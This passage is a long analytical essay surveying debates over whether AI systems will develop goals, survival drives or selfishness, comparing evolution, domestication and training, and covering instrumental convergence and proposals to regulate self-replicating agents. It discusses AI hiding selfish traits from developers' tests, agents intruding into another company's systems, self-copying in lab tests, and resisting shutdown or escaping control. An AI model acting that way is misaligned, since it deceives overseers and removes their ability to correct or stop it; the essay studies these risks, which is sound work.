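Evolution and machine learning differ in what has to survive. An animal that fails to keep itself alive long enough to breed leaves no copies of its genes. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it makes fewer errors, and researchers keep the designs and data that work. The training objective doesn't include the model's own survival. Even a poor intermediate version is useful, because the next adjustment starts from it.

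People will want AI that remembers what it has learned, but such a system doesn't need a lasting self. Drexler's example is fleet learning, in which many copies of a system pool their experience. Suppose a thousand delivery robots send what they learned each day to a shared model. The knowledge could last for decades, and the owner could scrap any one robot without losing it. Caring about their own survival wouldn't make the robots better at their job.

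Still, people can choose to give AI systems continuity and agency even when they don't need to. A company that wants an AI to run a warehouse for a year has good reasons to provide both. Drexler accepts this and distinguishes between two kinds of agency. Foundational agency is the kind organisms have, in which survival and reproduction shape everything else. Contingent agency comes from particular conditions, such as a design that keeps a goal in place over time, training by reward or the pursuit of profit. It can also come from imitation, since language models learn from text about people who want to gain power and stay alive. Drexler doesn't think training by reward has to produce a lasting desire. He notes that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play often, or at all.

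He considers contingent agency easier to deal with because people can change the training, design or rules. That may be so, but a trait can be contingent in origin and still be hard to change. A child's first language depends on where she grows up, but she cannot simply unlearn it as an adult.

Drexler also argues that the burden of proof lies with believers in the creature frame, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, whereas he only has to show that some capable systems can remain under control. His example is a "structured agency architecture". To plan a new railway, some AI systems would draft routes and others would criticise them. People would choose a route, and further systems would carry out limited tasks with limited budgets and report the results. Organisations already handle big projects this way, and every part would benefit from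 more intelligence.

The objection is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is bound to rebel. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that a disaster is fairly likely, because that risk depends on what people actually build. Even if safe intelligent systems are possible, the next one built may not be safe. If a single uncontrolled system could do enormous harm, anyone who uses the objection to offer reassurance must also argue that nearly all systems will be safe.

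### Two meanings of "goal"

Boudry (2026) thinks that much of the confusion comes from the word "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, from those of digital systems, which are narrow targets that depend on context. He writes that if nobody asks today's AI systems anything, they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

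Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings imitate something else doesn't know that it is deceiving a bird, but its genes become more common if the trick works. Boudry says that a language model in use is different, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He thinks its deception is only an appearance, like the romance of a chatbot that declares its love.

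Boudry's test may not favour him as clearly as he thinks. If users prefer a model that flatters and misleads them, its developer may base the next model on it, and the misleading behaviour will spread to later models. The individual chatbot has nothing to gain from this, but selection can favour a deceptive trait without the individual understanding it, as with a moth's wing pattern. Boudry can reply that the developer is free to choose otherwise, in which case the disagreement is about how well people control which systems spread.

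Another dispute is whether it helps to speak of an AI's drives at all. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an optimistic scenario called *Plan A*. Séb Krier of Google objected that *Plan A* still assumes that capable AI must come as a single entity with its own drives. The group answered that engineers at the leading companies talk about AI motivations because doing so helps them predict behaviour, and that the scenario contains many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks the second answer misses Krier's point, which was to ask whether any one system's goals are coherent enough to make it a unified agent, however many systems there are.

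If a model has something like a drive, it should pursue the same aim when its role, task and instructions change. If it is only playing a role, the aim should disappear when the role changes, and the model would have trouble carrying out a secret plan across thousands of separate conversations. It could still do a lot of damage within hours, and Boudry himself admits that an AI imitating deceptive humans can be "worrying enough".

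Heylighen distinguishes animals from AI by the way living things maintain themselves. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if the process stops, so some things are good for it and others are bad. He calls AI "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from somebody else. If the power fails at a data centre, the model running there stops, and the staff have to restore the electricity. He says such a model can have acquired preferences but not inherent values.

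The lack of a metabolism may matter a great deal for whether AI can suffer, but it matters less for whether AI can be dangerous. An AI agent assigned to keep a data centre running would take steps to restore the power if it failed, even without a metabolism. Getting its goal from someone else would not make the agent safer, just as a mercenary is no less dangerous to his opponents because he fights for somebody else's cause.

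### The orthogonality thesis

Both sides say that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

Bostrom uses the thesis that intelligence and goals are orthogonal, or independent, to warn that a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. In his example, a superintelligent AI wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Pinker makes fun of this example, yet he relies on the same independence when he says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and concludes that an intelligent machine need not be a conqueror. Drexler cites Bostrom's book when he states the same thesis.

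They can both be right, because the thesis concerns only what is possible. To estimate how likely AI is to have dangerous goals, one has to know how people will train it and what they will use it for.

Bostrom says that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Drexler goes further and says that an intelligent system needn't act on a final goal at all. Some people who are very worried about AI agree with Drexler. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that understands the world without wanting anything from it. Bengio (2025) says in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors that are also agents make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors. One could therefore accept everything Pinker says about thinking and wanting and still fear the outcome, because companies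 are building agents instead.

Heylighen is on the reassuring side, but he denies that the thesis applies to language models. He bases this on what AI researchers call the frame problem, the impossibility of checking everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Animals manage because their values direct their attention to what matters, and Heylighen argues that language models manage because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. In his example, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, since nothing in its training makes this a plausible next step.

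An intelligent system probably needs some values to tell it what to notice, but they don't have to be good values. A burglar walking down a street is good at noticing unlocked windows and unlit houses because he wants to break in. The frame problem is therefore an argument against intelligence with no values at all, but it doesn't make high intelligence with bad values any less possible.

Heylighen expects AI to learn good values from human writing because authors usually write what their readers find morally acceptable. But people have also written many crime novels and histories of war, and Drexler sees the same body of text as one way AI could pick up dangerous human habits. Heylighen doesn't rely on the texts alone. He also wants developers to add guardrails, for instance to stop a model from blackmailing a user's boss to save the user's job.

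### Why definitions matter

Some of the disagreement depends on what people mean by intelligence. If it means the ability to solve problems, a system can be extremely intelligent while doing nothing until somebody asks. Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about achieving goals, is more demanding. Their formula gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes ten extra bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight.

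A system that understood every environment perfectly but did nothing to earn rewards would get a low score. Under this definition, an intelligent system must be good at pursuing goals, so intelligence includes some agency. But each environment supplies its own reward, and the formula does not require the system to keep pursuing any goal after the test.

AI researchers have often thought of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Wladawsky-Berger (2022), summarising Stuart Russell, explains that the field's founders borrowed the idea of rational human action in the 1950s and called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives. Boudry suspects that such definitions lead people to assume that any intelligent being must have goals in life. Drexler considers the goal-based definition too narrow, because writing insightful answers to questions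 surely counts as intelligent.

The species comparison is missing a premise, and neither definition of intelligence supplies it without further argument. If intelligence means solving problems, the evidence that AI is becoming more intelligent is overwhelming, but we would still need to show that such an AI will act on goals of its own. If intelligence means achieving goals, a superintelligent AI is by definition very good at achieving its goals, but it is harder to show that people will build one, and an AI's proof of a difficult theorem is only partial evidence that they will. It is a mistake to use the first definition to argue that superintelligence is coming and the second to argue that it will be dangerous.

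### Which arguments make the mistake?

The popular slogan confuses intelligence with agency, because it has no premise about goals. Pinker describes it as the belief that because humans used their intelligence to "domesticate or exterminate" less gifted animals, a super-smart AI would do the same to us. Anyone who finds this convincing is assuming that the AI would resemble evolved creatures.

Russell's argument does not confuse intelligence with agency, because he bases his premise about goals on how engineers work. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he calls giving machines a fixed objective the standard model of AI. When LeCun and Zador's article led to a public debate in 2019, Russell replied with his coffee example. The French newsletter Parlons Futur reproduces his summary, in which the robot needs "no built-in survival instinct", no hatred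 and no desire for power, only the wish to fetch the coffee successfully.

Pinker also replies to this sort of danger by saying that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. He adds that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand a simple request, because working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. He was right about understanding. Today's chatbots correctly interpret "kill the light" as a request to flip a switch. But his own first argument, that being smart is different from wanting something, applies here too. A system can understand what people mean without caring about it, just as a con artist uses his understanding of what his victims want to cheat them.

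Critics can still challenge Russell's premise by asking whether future AI will follow the standard model. A chatbot that answers whatever it is asked doesn't obviously pursue one fixed objective. But LeCun wants to build systems that have objectives. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, covered by The Decoder, he said that danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that language models cannot plan well enough to pose an existential threat. For smarter systems he proposed built-in goals, with guardrails that rule out certain actions as social inhibitions do in people. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes how such a system would plan by predicting the results of possible actions and searching for a sequence that leads to a desired state.

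A system like that would have agency, at least while it worked on a task. Its safety would depend on whether people had chosen its goals and guardrails well, which is what worries Russell. LeCun is confident that people can choose them well. He expects machines to equal humans in every domain eventually, but says that "we will still be their boss" and compares them to research assistants. His claim is about engineering, and the difference between thinking and wanting doesn't support it.

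His account of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face has the same weakness. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and that the company had designed the barriers around them badly. If so, the incident is not evidence that the agents had a will of their own, but it does suggest that agents without one can break into another company's computers while working on an assigned task. In Seoul that October, LeCun gave a different reason not to worry. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, quotes him as saying that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. That may be true, but this reassurance will weaken as AI improves, whereas the conflation objection, if sound, would hold at any level of intelligence.

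Ngo states the premise as a separate step and has the least confidence in it of his four premises, so for him the objection is a reason to lower one probability. In the made-up example from earlier, someone persuaded by Drexler might lower the probability of agency from 0.5 to 0.1, which reduces the chance of losing control from about 0.22 to about 0.04. That is a large reduction, but 4 percent is still a high risk for an outcome this serious.

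Hinton is harder to classify because he says different things on different occasions. His remark that a less intelligent thing almost never controls a more intelligent one leaves out motives and, taken alone, confuses intelligence with agency. But in Las Vegas he said he expected AI to seek survival and control because of instrumental convergence, which assumes a system that is already an agent. As Drexler points out, Bostrom's version also applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about goals. Hinton therefore does give a reason to expect these motives, but only in AI that people have made into agents.

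Zador and LeCun reassure readers by saying that AI never went through natural selection, but Hendrycks argues that AI is going through it now. If he is right, their own reasoning suggests that AI could develop a survival instinct, since they agree that selection gave animals theirs. Boudry concedes that evolution in the wild could give AI lasting drives after millions of rounds of reproduction.

Selection could make AI selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense long before it had any goals. A flattering chatbot that people keep copying would be selfish in this sense, but the word may still lead some of his readers to picture a system that cares about itself.

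### AI that pleases people

Drexler fears something close to that kind of chatbot. He doesn't think his argument shows that AI is safe. He says that AI systems do behave as if they had goals, and that the arguments about instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions are met. But he thinks people who imagine AI as a creature look for danger in the wrong place. Because people choose the systems they find useful and pleasant, he expects AI to become very good at giving us what we appear to want.

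Social media algorithms already show how systems can cause harm without pursuing goals of their own. Companies selected them to hold people's attention, and they did, and in Drexler's view they produced addiction, polarisation and the loss of a shared picture of reality. He expects AI that optimises for our momentary approval to threaten human judgement, abilities and values. He thinks this may be more insidious than a rebellion, because the harm comes from the system succeeding at what it was selected to do.

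Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion. He describes AI as the opposite of a rival for power, because people select it for being submissive. He worries about users who already have unrealistic beliefs or are in distress. Some people have become paranoid or psychotic, or have killed themselves, after chatbots encouraged them to take their ideas further. A friend might have argued with them or called a doctor, but a system that has learned to satisfy its users is less likely to do so.

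These harms don't require AI to have agency. They could contribute to succession by consent if people came to rely on pleasant advice so much that they could no longer make decisions without it.

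## The view that AI is domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on a comparison between dogs and AI assistants that spread because people like them. They grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection has made most animals selfish. But they argue that meeting these conditions cannot be enough to make AI selfish, because dogs meet them too and most dogs are friendly.

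The paper grew out of a disagreement between Boudry and Friederich. Boudry writes in a popular summary of it that Friederich was much more worried about AI than he was, and that they had been trying to persuade each other for years. By the end, Friederich worried less about evolution producing selfish AI, though he still feared other disasters, and Boudry took evolutionary risks more seriously than before.

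### More and less Darwinian

Populations that meet Lewontin's minimum conditions can still differ greatly. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that come in degrees, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how much success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. Finches are a paradigm case of natural selection, while empires are a marginal one because they can grow at their neighbours' expense but have no offspring.

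Boudry and Friederich discuss several dimensions on which AI development differs from evolution in the wild. Four of them matter most here, and dogs make a useful comparison:

| | Finches | Dogs | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes |
| Size of steps | Usually small | Usually small | Small updates and complete redesigns |
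| Inheritance | From two parents | From two parents | From earlier models, rivals' products and shared research |
| What decides who reproduces | Food, weather, rivals and mates | Breeders | Developers, customers and regulators |

In living things, variation starts with copying errors. The machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, which would mean 30,000 errors in a genome the length of ours, about three billion letters. Proofreading and repair cut the rate to one in ten billion or less, so an average copy contains fewer than one error. Computers also copy files very accurately, and a random change to a model's weights is unlikely to improve it. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks doesn't make clear where AI's mutations will come from. At present they come mainly from developers, who have some idea of what a change will do, much as an aircraft designer uses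 aerodynamics to choose a wing shape instead of trying shapes at random.

Developers can also abandon a design and start again, or borrow from a competitor, especially one that publishes its models. Biologists call such borrowing horizontal transmission, as opposed to vertical transmission from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" as borrowing tangles lineages. Bacteria are a counterexample. They also borrow genes, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, yet the spread of antibiotic resistance is among the clearest observed cases of natural selection.

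They give the most weight to direction by intelligent agents, who can both propose changes and choose among the results. They consider choosing more important, and the table supports this view. Dogs differ from finches only in the last row, yet that difference was enough to turn wolves into domestic animals.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-improving system mentioned earlier, a language model rewrites the code of a programming agent, including the code the agent uses to improve itself. But people set the standard for choosing among the resulting agents. As Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an agent's chance of leaving offspring depends largely on its scores on two sets of programming tasks that humans picked.

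AI could also take over some of the direction. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution from "agent-directed" evolution, in which AI agents decide where to search for improvements. People might still make the final choice, but if AI drafted all the options, it would have a good deal of influence over that choice, as a civil servant does when drafting options for a minister.

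### Two meanings of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich's main charge is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In the minimal sense, Lewontin's conditions are enough for it. In the narrower sense it is also blind, meaning that nobody is choosing. Their complaint is easiest to see if we shorten his argument to three lines:

1. AI systems undergo natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness.
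3. AI systems will therefore tend to become selfish.

Lewontin's conditions establish the first premise only in the minimal sense of "selection". The evidence for the second premise, such as lions that kill cubs, comes from blind selection. Dogs are a counterexample to the second premise if both premises use the minimal sense. If both use the blind sense, the first premise is doubtful because companies choose which models to release.

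Darwin moved gradually between the two senses. *On the Origin of Species* begins with breeders who select on purpose, goes on to people who change a breed without meaning to by keeping their favourite animals, and then turns to nature. But he also wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the creature itself. Sharp teeth and suspicion of strangers helped wolves survive, while a spaniel's soft ears spread because people liked them.

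Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix. Boudry and Friederich mention only one of his reasons for setting the distinction aside, a remark he takes from Godfrey-Smith that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". That would be a poor reason to ignore the distinction in a forecast about AI. He has a better main reason, which is that competition leaves the people doing the selecting little real choice. He adds that they may choose too late, because once people depend on a system, replacing it could be as hard as shutting down the internet to build a more secure one.

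But a breeder under pressure still selects deliberately. A dairy farmer close to bankruptcy may have to breed for milk, but he still decides which cows have calves. Competition forces people to select for what sells. Whether this makes AI selfish depends on whether the traits that sell also harm people, and we can't learn that by calling the process natural or artificial.

### What domestication does

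Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most of them choose their own mates.

Dogs show how such control can breed selfishness out. Dogs differ in aggression, and their puppies inherit some of the difference. Owners often put down a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so aggression reduces fitness and meekness spreads. Boudry and Friederich think companies treat AI in much the same way. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his spouse, its developer hurries to correct it.

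Boudry and Friederich find it misleading to call the spaniel's genes selfish for "tricking" people into breeding more spaniels, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. Müller and his colleagues, whose distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios resembles the one between domesticated and feral AI, are less sure. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC. Boudry replies that this is only the familiar problem of addiction. He has a point, since nobody thinks cannabis controls people. But the THC that growers selected for harms some users, and a chatbot could also harm users through the traits it was selected for.

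Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders made some fighting dogs vicious, and these dogs occasionally attack their owners. An army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would have domesticated AI in the technical sense. Controlling reproduction lets people decide which traits spread, but they may choose dangerous ones.

Breeding is also imperfect. In his popular account, Boudry notes that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still bite and pigs still struggle against slaughter. He contrasts them with a cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that wants to be eaten and recommends cuts of its own meat. He thinks developers should similarly aim for AI that shows no hint of resistance to being switched off. They may have an easier job than dog breeders did because AI has no wild ancestor whose survival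 instinct they need to remove, although it does learn from the writings of people, who have that instinct.

Control over copying is looser for AI models that anyone can download. Müller and colleagues object that users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which of these models spread, and they think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, often without realising they were breeding them. He adds that people with different tastes select for different traits, as they did with dogs, so a single selfish type is less likely to dominate everywhere.

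This argument is a good reply to the claim that all AI will become selfish. It helps less if a few dangerous systems are enough to do great harm, because having many harmless systems would not protect people from them. Organizations that want different things from an AI agent may also share some preferences. A law firm and a shipping company, for example, would both like one that needs little supervision.

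### Reactors and aircraft

If competition between companies were enough to make products dangerous, older technologies should have become more dangerous over time. Boudry and Friederich cite flying as one counterexample. It has become much safer, partly because airlines publicise their safety records and a serious lapse can ruin an airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

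Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste, although early critics predicted that companies would cut corners in a race to build cheap reactors. Strict regulation helped make it safe, and Boudry gives much of the credit to the public's fear of radiation, which he thinks has even made reactors excessively safe. Boudry and Friederich therefore conclude only that competition need not erode safety if customers, regulators and courts reward safety.

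They also discuss two ways in which AI is harder to regulate. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a system that does almost any job. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with many uses also faces many tests and rules, none of which would favour selfishness in particular.

The other difficulty is that engineers understand reactors far better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich answer that farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing anything about genes. They concede that the results could be unpleasant, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. So not understanding how a system works makes accidents more likely, but it doesn't make selection favour selfishness.

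Hendrycks also distinguishes AI from radiation, which may spread without trying to and doesn't plan around the people containing it. This difference matters only if AI becomes selfish, so it is evidence of how bad that outcome would be, but not of how likely it is.

Neither side discusses a weakness in the comparison with aviation. Aviation became safe largely because engineers learned from investigating crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. Developers can learn from AI's small failures in the same way, but not from a failure that leaves them unable to correct the system.

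### AI that understands the test

An AI system might know what its developers are selecting for, whereas a puppy doesn't know why the breeder keeps it and sells its brother. Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for a system's knowledge of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. Boudry and Friederich expect companies to have strong incentives to build situationally aware systems, because such systems would be much more powerful. A slightly selfish system that knew its developers were weeding out selfishness would have a reason to hide its selfishness.

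Boudry and Friederich accept this but call the argument circular or nearly so. They argue that the system deceives its developers because it is already selfish, so its deception cannot explain how AI became selfish. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that selection creates selfishness where there was none.

It does not remove the danger, because a motive for hiding need not be selfish or come from selection. If training gave a system a strong aim of any kind, the system might conceal a plan that its developers would otherwise stop. Boudry and Friederich don't rule out such disasters, but they set them aside because they would not involve natural selection. They admit that this would be "a small consolation" to the victims.

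Selection can also favour hidden faults without any system trying to hide them. Suppose that 100 variants of a model behave selfishly, 90 of them openly and 10 only in situations the tests don't cover well. Each round of testing removes 95 percent of the open cases and 20 percent of the hidden ones. After one round, on average 4.5 open cases and 8 hidden ones remain. After three rounds, about 5 remain, nearly all hidden. The tests have eliminated about 95 percent of the selfish variants, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but the survivors are the ones the tests are worst at finding.

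HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* uses antibiotics and pesticides to make the general point that imperfect control over reproduction selects for the ability to escape that control. In the example, though, the hidden variants still became rarer. They would spread only if people copied them more often than honest variants, or if new ones appeared faster than the tests removed them.

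Boudry and Friederich say that selection could cause deception in AI only if the deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and breeding against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is pushing companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on tests of it. The higher scores are encouraging evidence about the faults the tests can detect, but much weaker evidence about other faults.

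### Breeders who want something else

Even if developers could detect every trait, some might want dangerous ones. Boudry argues that even hostile states would not want selfish AI. A general may want robots that kill anyone he chooses, but he would not want them to kill him when he gets in their way. Boudry compares companies that build addictive AI to tobacco companies, whose products do harm because people designed them to make money. In both cases he blames the breeders' intentions rather than blind evolution.

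He may be right about the blame, but these breeders could still want traits that make a system hard to control. A criminal wants malware that survives attempts to delete it. An army wants a drone that continues its mission when the enemy jams its radio, but such a drone is also harder for the army to call back. Neither wants a disloyal machine, but if either lost control of its system, the system would already have some of the traits needed to persist on its own.

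Müller and colleagues also worry about the ordinary case, because breeding AI for intelligence could help it evade its breeders. Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. That is true, and it shows again that ability doesn't create a wish to escape. But a program trying to escape would get little use from chess skill and a great deal from skill at programming and persuasion. The chess example therefore offers little reassurance about what a more general system could do if it acquired a wish to escape in some other way.

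### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry put his case in a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* titled *Domesticated, not feral*. Most of the exchange is about how close uncontrolled evolution is. In their reply of 2 July, Müller and colleagues note that Boudry agrees with them about its danger but thinks they have "overstated" how close it is.

Müller and colleagues repeat that breeders who judge complex AI by its behaviour will miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry thinks this is probably true but says that all breeders worked this way until recently. He is right about breeders, but their dogs were not identical copies. A hidden fault in one dog may lead to a few people being bitten, whereas a hidden fault in a widely used model is present in every copy.

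Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI power over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. Boudry again replies that language models only appear to deceive, because they have nothing to gain. He needs this claim to deny that AI is selfish, but it doesn't rebut the argument about power. A clerk who transfers money because of a forged message loses it even if the program that wrote the message had no interest in the outcome.

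The reply cites laboratory tests in which AI systems copied themselves as its evidence that the danger is close. Müller and colleagues do not attribute this ability to evolution. To evolve, a population of such systems would also have to pass on differences that affect how well its members spread. These results are a reason to watch for feral AI, but they don't show how soon it could establish itself.

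In their original paper, Müller and colleagues had also asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment" with AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI had been domesticated for its whole history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that people already knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach humans, and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

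They want regulation now, based on the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. He blames exaggerated fear of nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need special treatment. The harm done by caution also depends on the measure. A general ban on advanced AI would mean giving up a great deal, but most users would lose nothing from a ban on releasing programs that copy themselves.

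Neither side said how anyone could tell that a system was close to going feral. In a separate letter on 10 July, Rana and Singh proposed assessing five things:

- whether the system can create copies or new instances of itself without human help;
- whether changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting or merging models;
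- whether anything favours some variants over others, such as benchmark scores, sales or success at evading controls;
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workings of an institution.

Rana and Singh would have regulators ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry and to be able to revoke any variant. They would bar systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised.

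This is more useful than arguing over whether AI as a whole is domesticated, since the answer could differ between a company's chatbot and an agent with its own cloud account. But an ordinary commercial agent may already have a memory, a browser and developers who keep the best versions. The result will therefore depend largely on the first item, and regulators would still have to decide how much human help a system can receive and still count as copying itself.

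### If AI went feral

Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose, but he doesn't expect this to end civilisation. Computer viruses have spread for decades, and some change their own code to avoid detection, yet none has taken over the world's computers. Defenders study each new virus and update their software, and neither side wins for good. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

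Computer viruses are a weaker precedent than Boudry suggests. Boudry and Friederich's paper lists most of them as marginal cases of natural selection, because they copy themselves without mutation or recombination. People write the improved versions. Defenders have managed to live with software that copies itself, but that doesn't show they could keep up with software that also evolves. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria may be a closer comparison, since they evolve in response to our attempts to kill them. They have killed many people without bringing down a society, which somewhat supports Boudry's view, though bacteria can't plan.

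Humans hunted several large animal species to extinction at the end of the last ice age, which Boudry mentions as an exception to his rule about parasites and predators. He thinks feral AI would be different because the animals had nothing to match human intelligence, whereas people would have domesticated AI to help them hunt it down. This is plausible if the domesticated systems are at least as capable as the feral ones and stay loyal, so his confidence about feral AI depends on domestication having worked.

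AIs that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve blindly either. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent AI would leave its future to a "bumbling process" when it could design its own successors. Like Sutton, they suspect that natural selection will matter less as intelligence grows. That would weaken Hendrycks's prediction, but it wouldn't put people back in control. AIs that designed their own successors might not make them useful to people, just as cattle that managed their own breeding would have no reason to select for milk.

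Nobody in this dispute thinks it would be safe to let AI systems reproduce and compete freely. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of such competition would give AI animal-like agency, and that it might seek dominance and resist being switched off. They illustrate this with a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge jungle and lets millions of robots fight over a factory that builds copies of the winners. Hendrycks and Müller's group fear that competition could lead to something similar even if nobody deliberately sets up such a contest. Boudry thinks they overestimate how close that is, but he supports the group's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

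## Whether AI can acquire goals without natural selection

Boudry and Friederich expect free competition among AI systems to produce animal-like agency only after many generations. Other writers think AI could acquire goals much sooner, without any struggle for survival. A system might adopt subgoals that help with whatever it is already trying to do. It might also acquire goals through training or copy them from human writing. Developers might build systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful.

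How long a goal lasts matters because warnings about AI taking power by force usually assume goals that persist across tasks. A plumber's goal of stopping a leak ends when the leak is fixed, but his wish to own the business carries over from one job to the next and affects how he does all of them. An AI system whose goals end with each task can still do harm, but it has no reason to prepare for a takeover during a task such as translating a letter.

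### Reasoning from one goal to another

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would develop further aims unless its designers counteracted them. In one of his examples, a robot whose only goal is to play chess would resist being switched off, since it cannot play while it is off, and would try to get more computing power to help it win. Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence. His list of shared subgoals includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Rogelberg reports that Hinton lists only two, staying alive and getting more control.

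Drexler, who limits the thesis to systems that act on final goals, notes in *The Resource Frame* that such goals are by definition long-term. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that gaining control of some resource costs an agent c units of effort, and that the resource then adds b units of progress for every hour the agent keeps working. Over T hours, the effort pays only if

bT > c.

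If c is 100 and b is 1, an agent should go after the resource for a year-long task but not for a ten-minute one. But staying switched on may take almost no effort, so Russell's coffee robot would have a reason to prevent a shutdown even if its only goal were the next cup.

Heylighen thinks the frame problem also rules out the thesis, because no physical computer could work out which action would best serve an agent's goal in the real world. But an agent can pursue a goal without calculating the best action, just as a chess program protects its king without examining every possible game.

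In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow investigates how strong the tendency would be by asking what a rational AI with randomly chosen desires would tend to choose. He finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more options later. He doesn't find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, and he concludes that the argument supports a forecast of catastrophe only weakly.

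Suppose an AI must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other leads to a room where the AI can choose among four. If every ranking of the five outcomes is equally likely, the AI's favourite is behind the second door four times out of five, so it will usually prefer to keep its options open. This doesn't settle whether it would resist being switched off, because the world goes on afterwards and an AI with random desires might like some of what follows. Developers also try to train systems to accept being switched off, rather than picking their desires at random, and we can't learn from decision theory how well they succeed.

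Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he doubts that it helps much in predicting what agents will do. Often we can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A large fortune and a seat in parliament, for example, are useful for different goals. Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. If he is right, the good behaviour of systems too weak to take over is limited evidence of how systems that could take over would behave.

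In Quillette, Boudry objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. The arguments above do all assume an AI that already has a goal. Reasoning can derive more goals from that one, but the first has to come from something other than reasoning.

### Training compared with evolution

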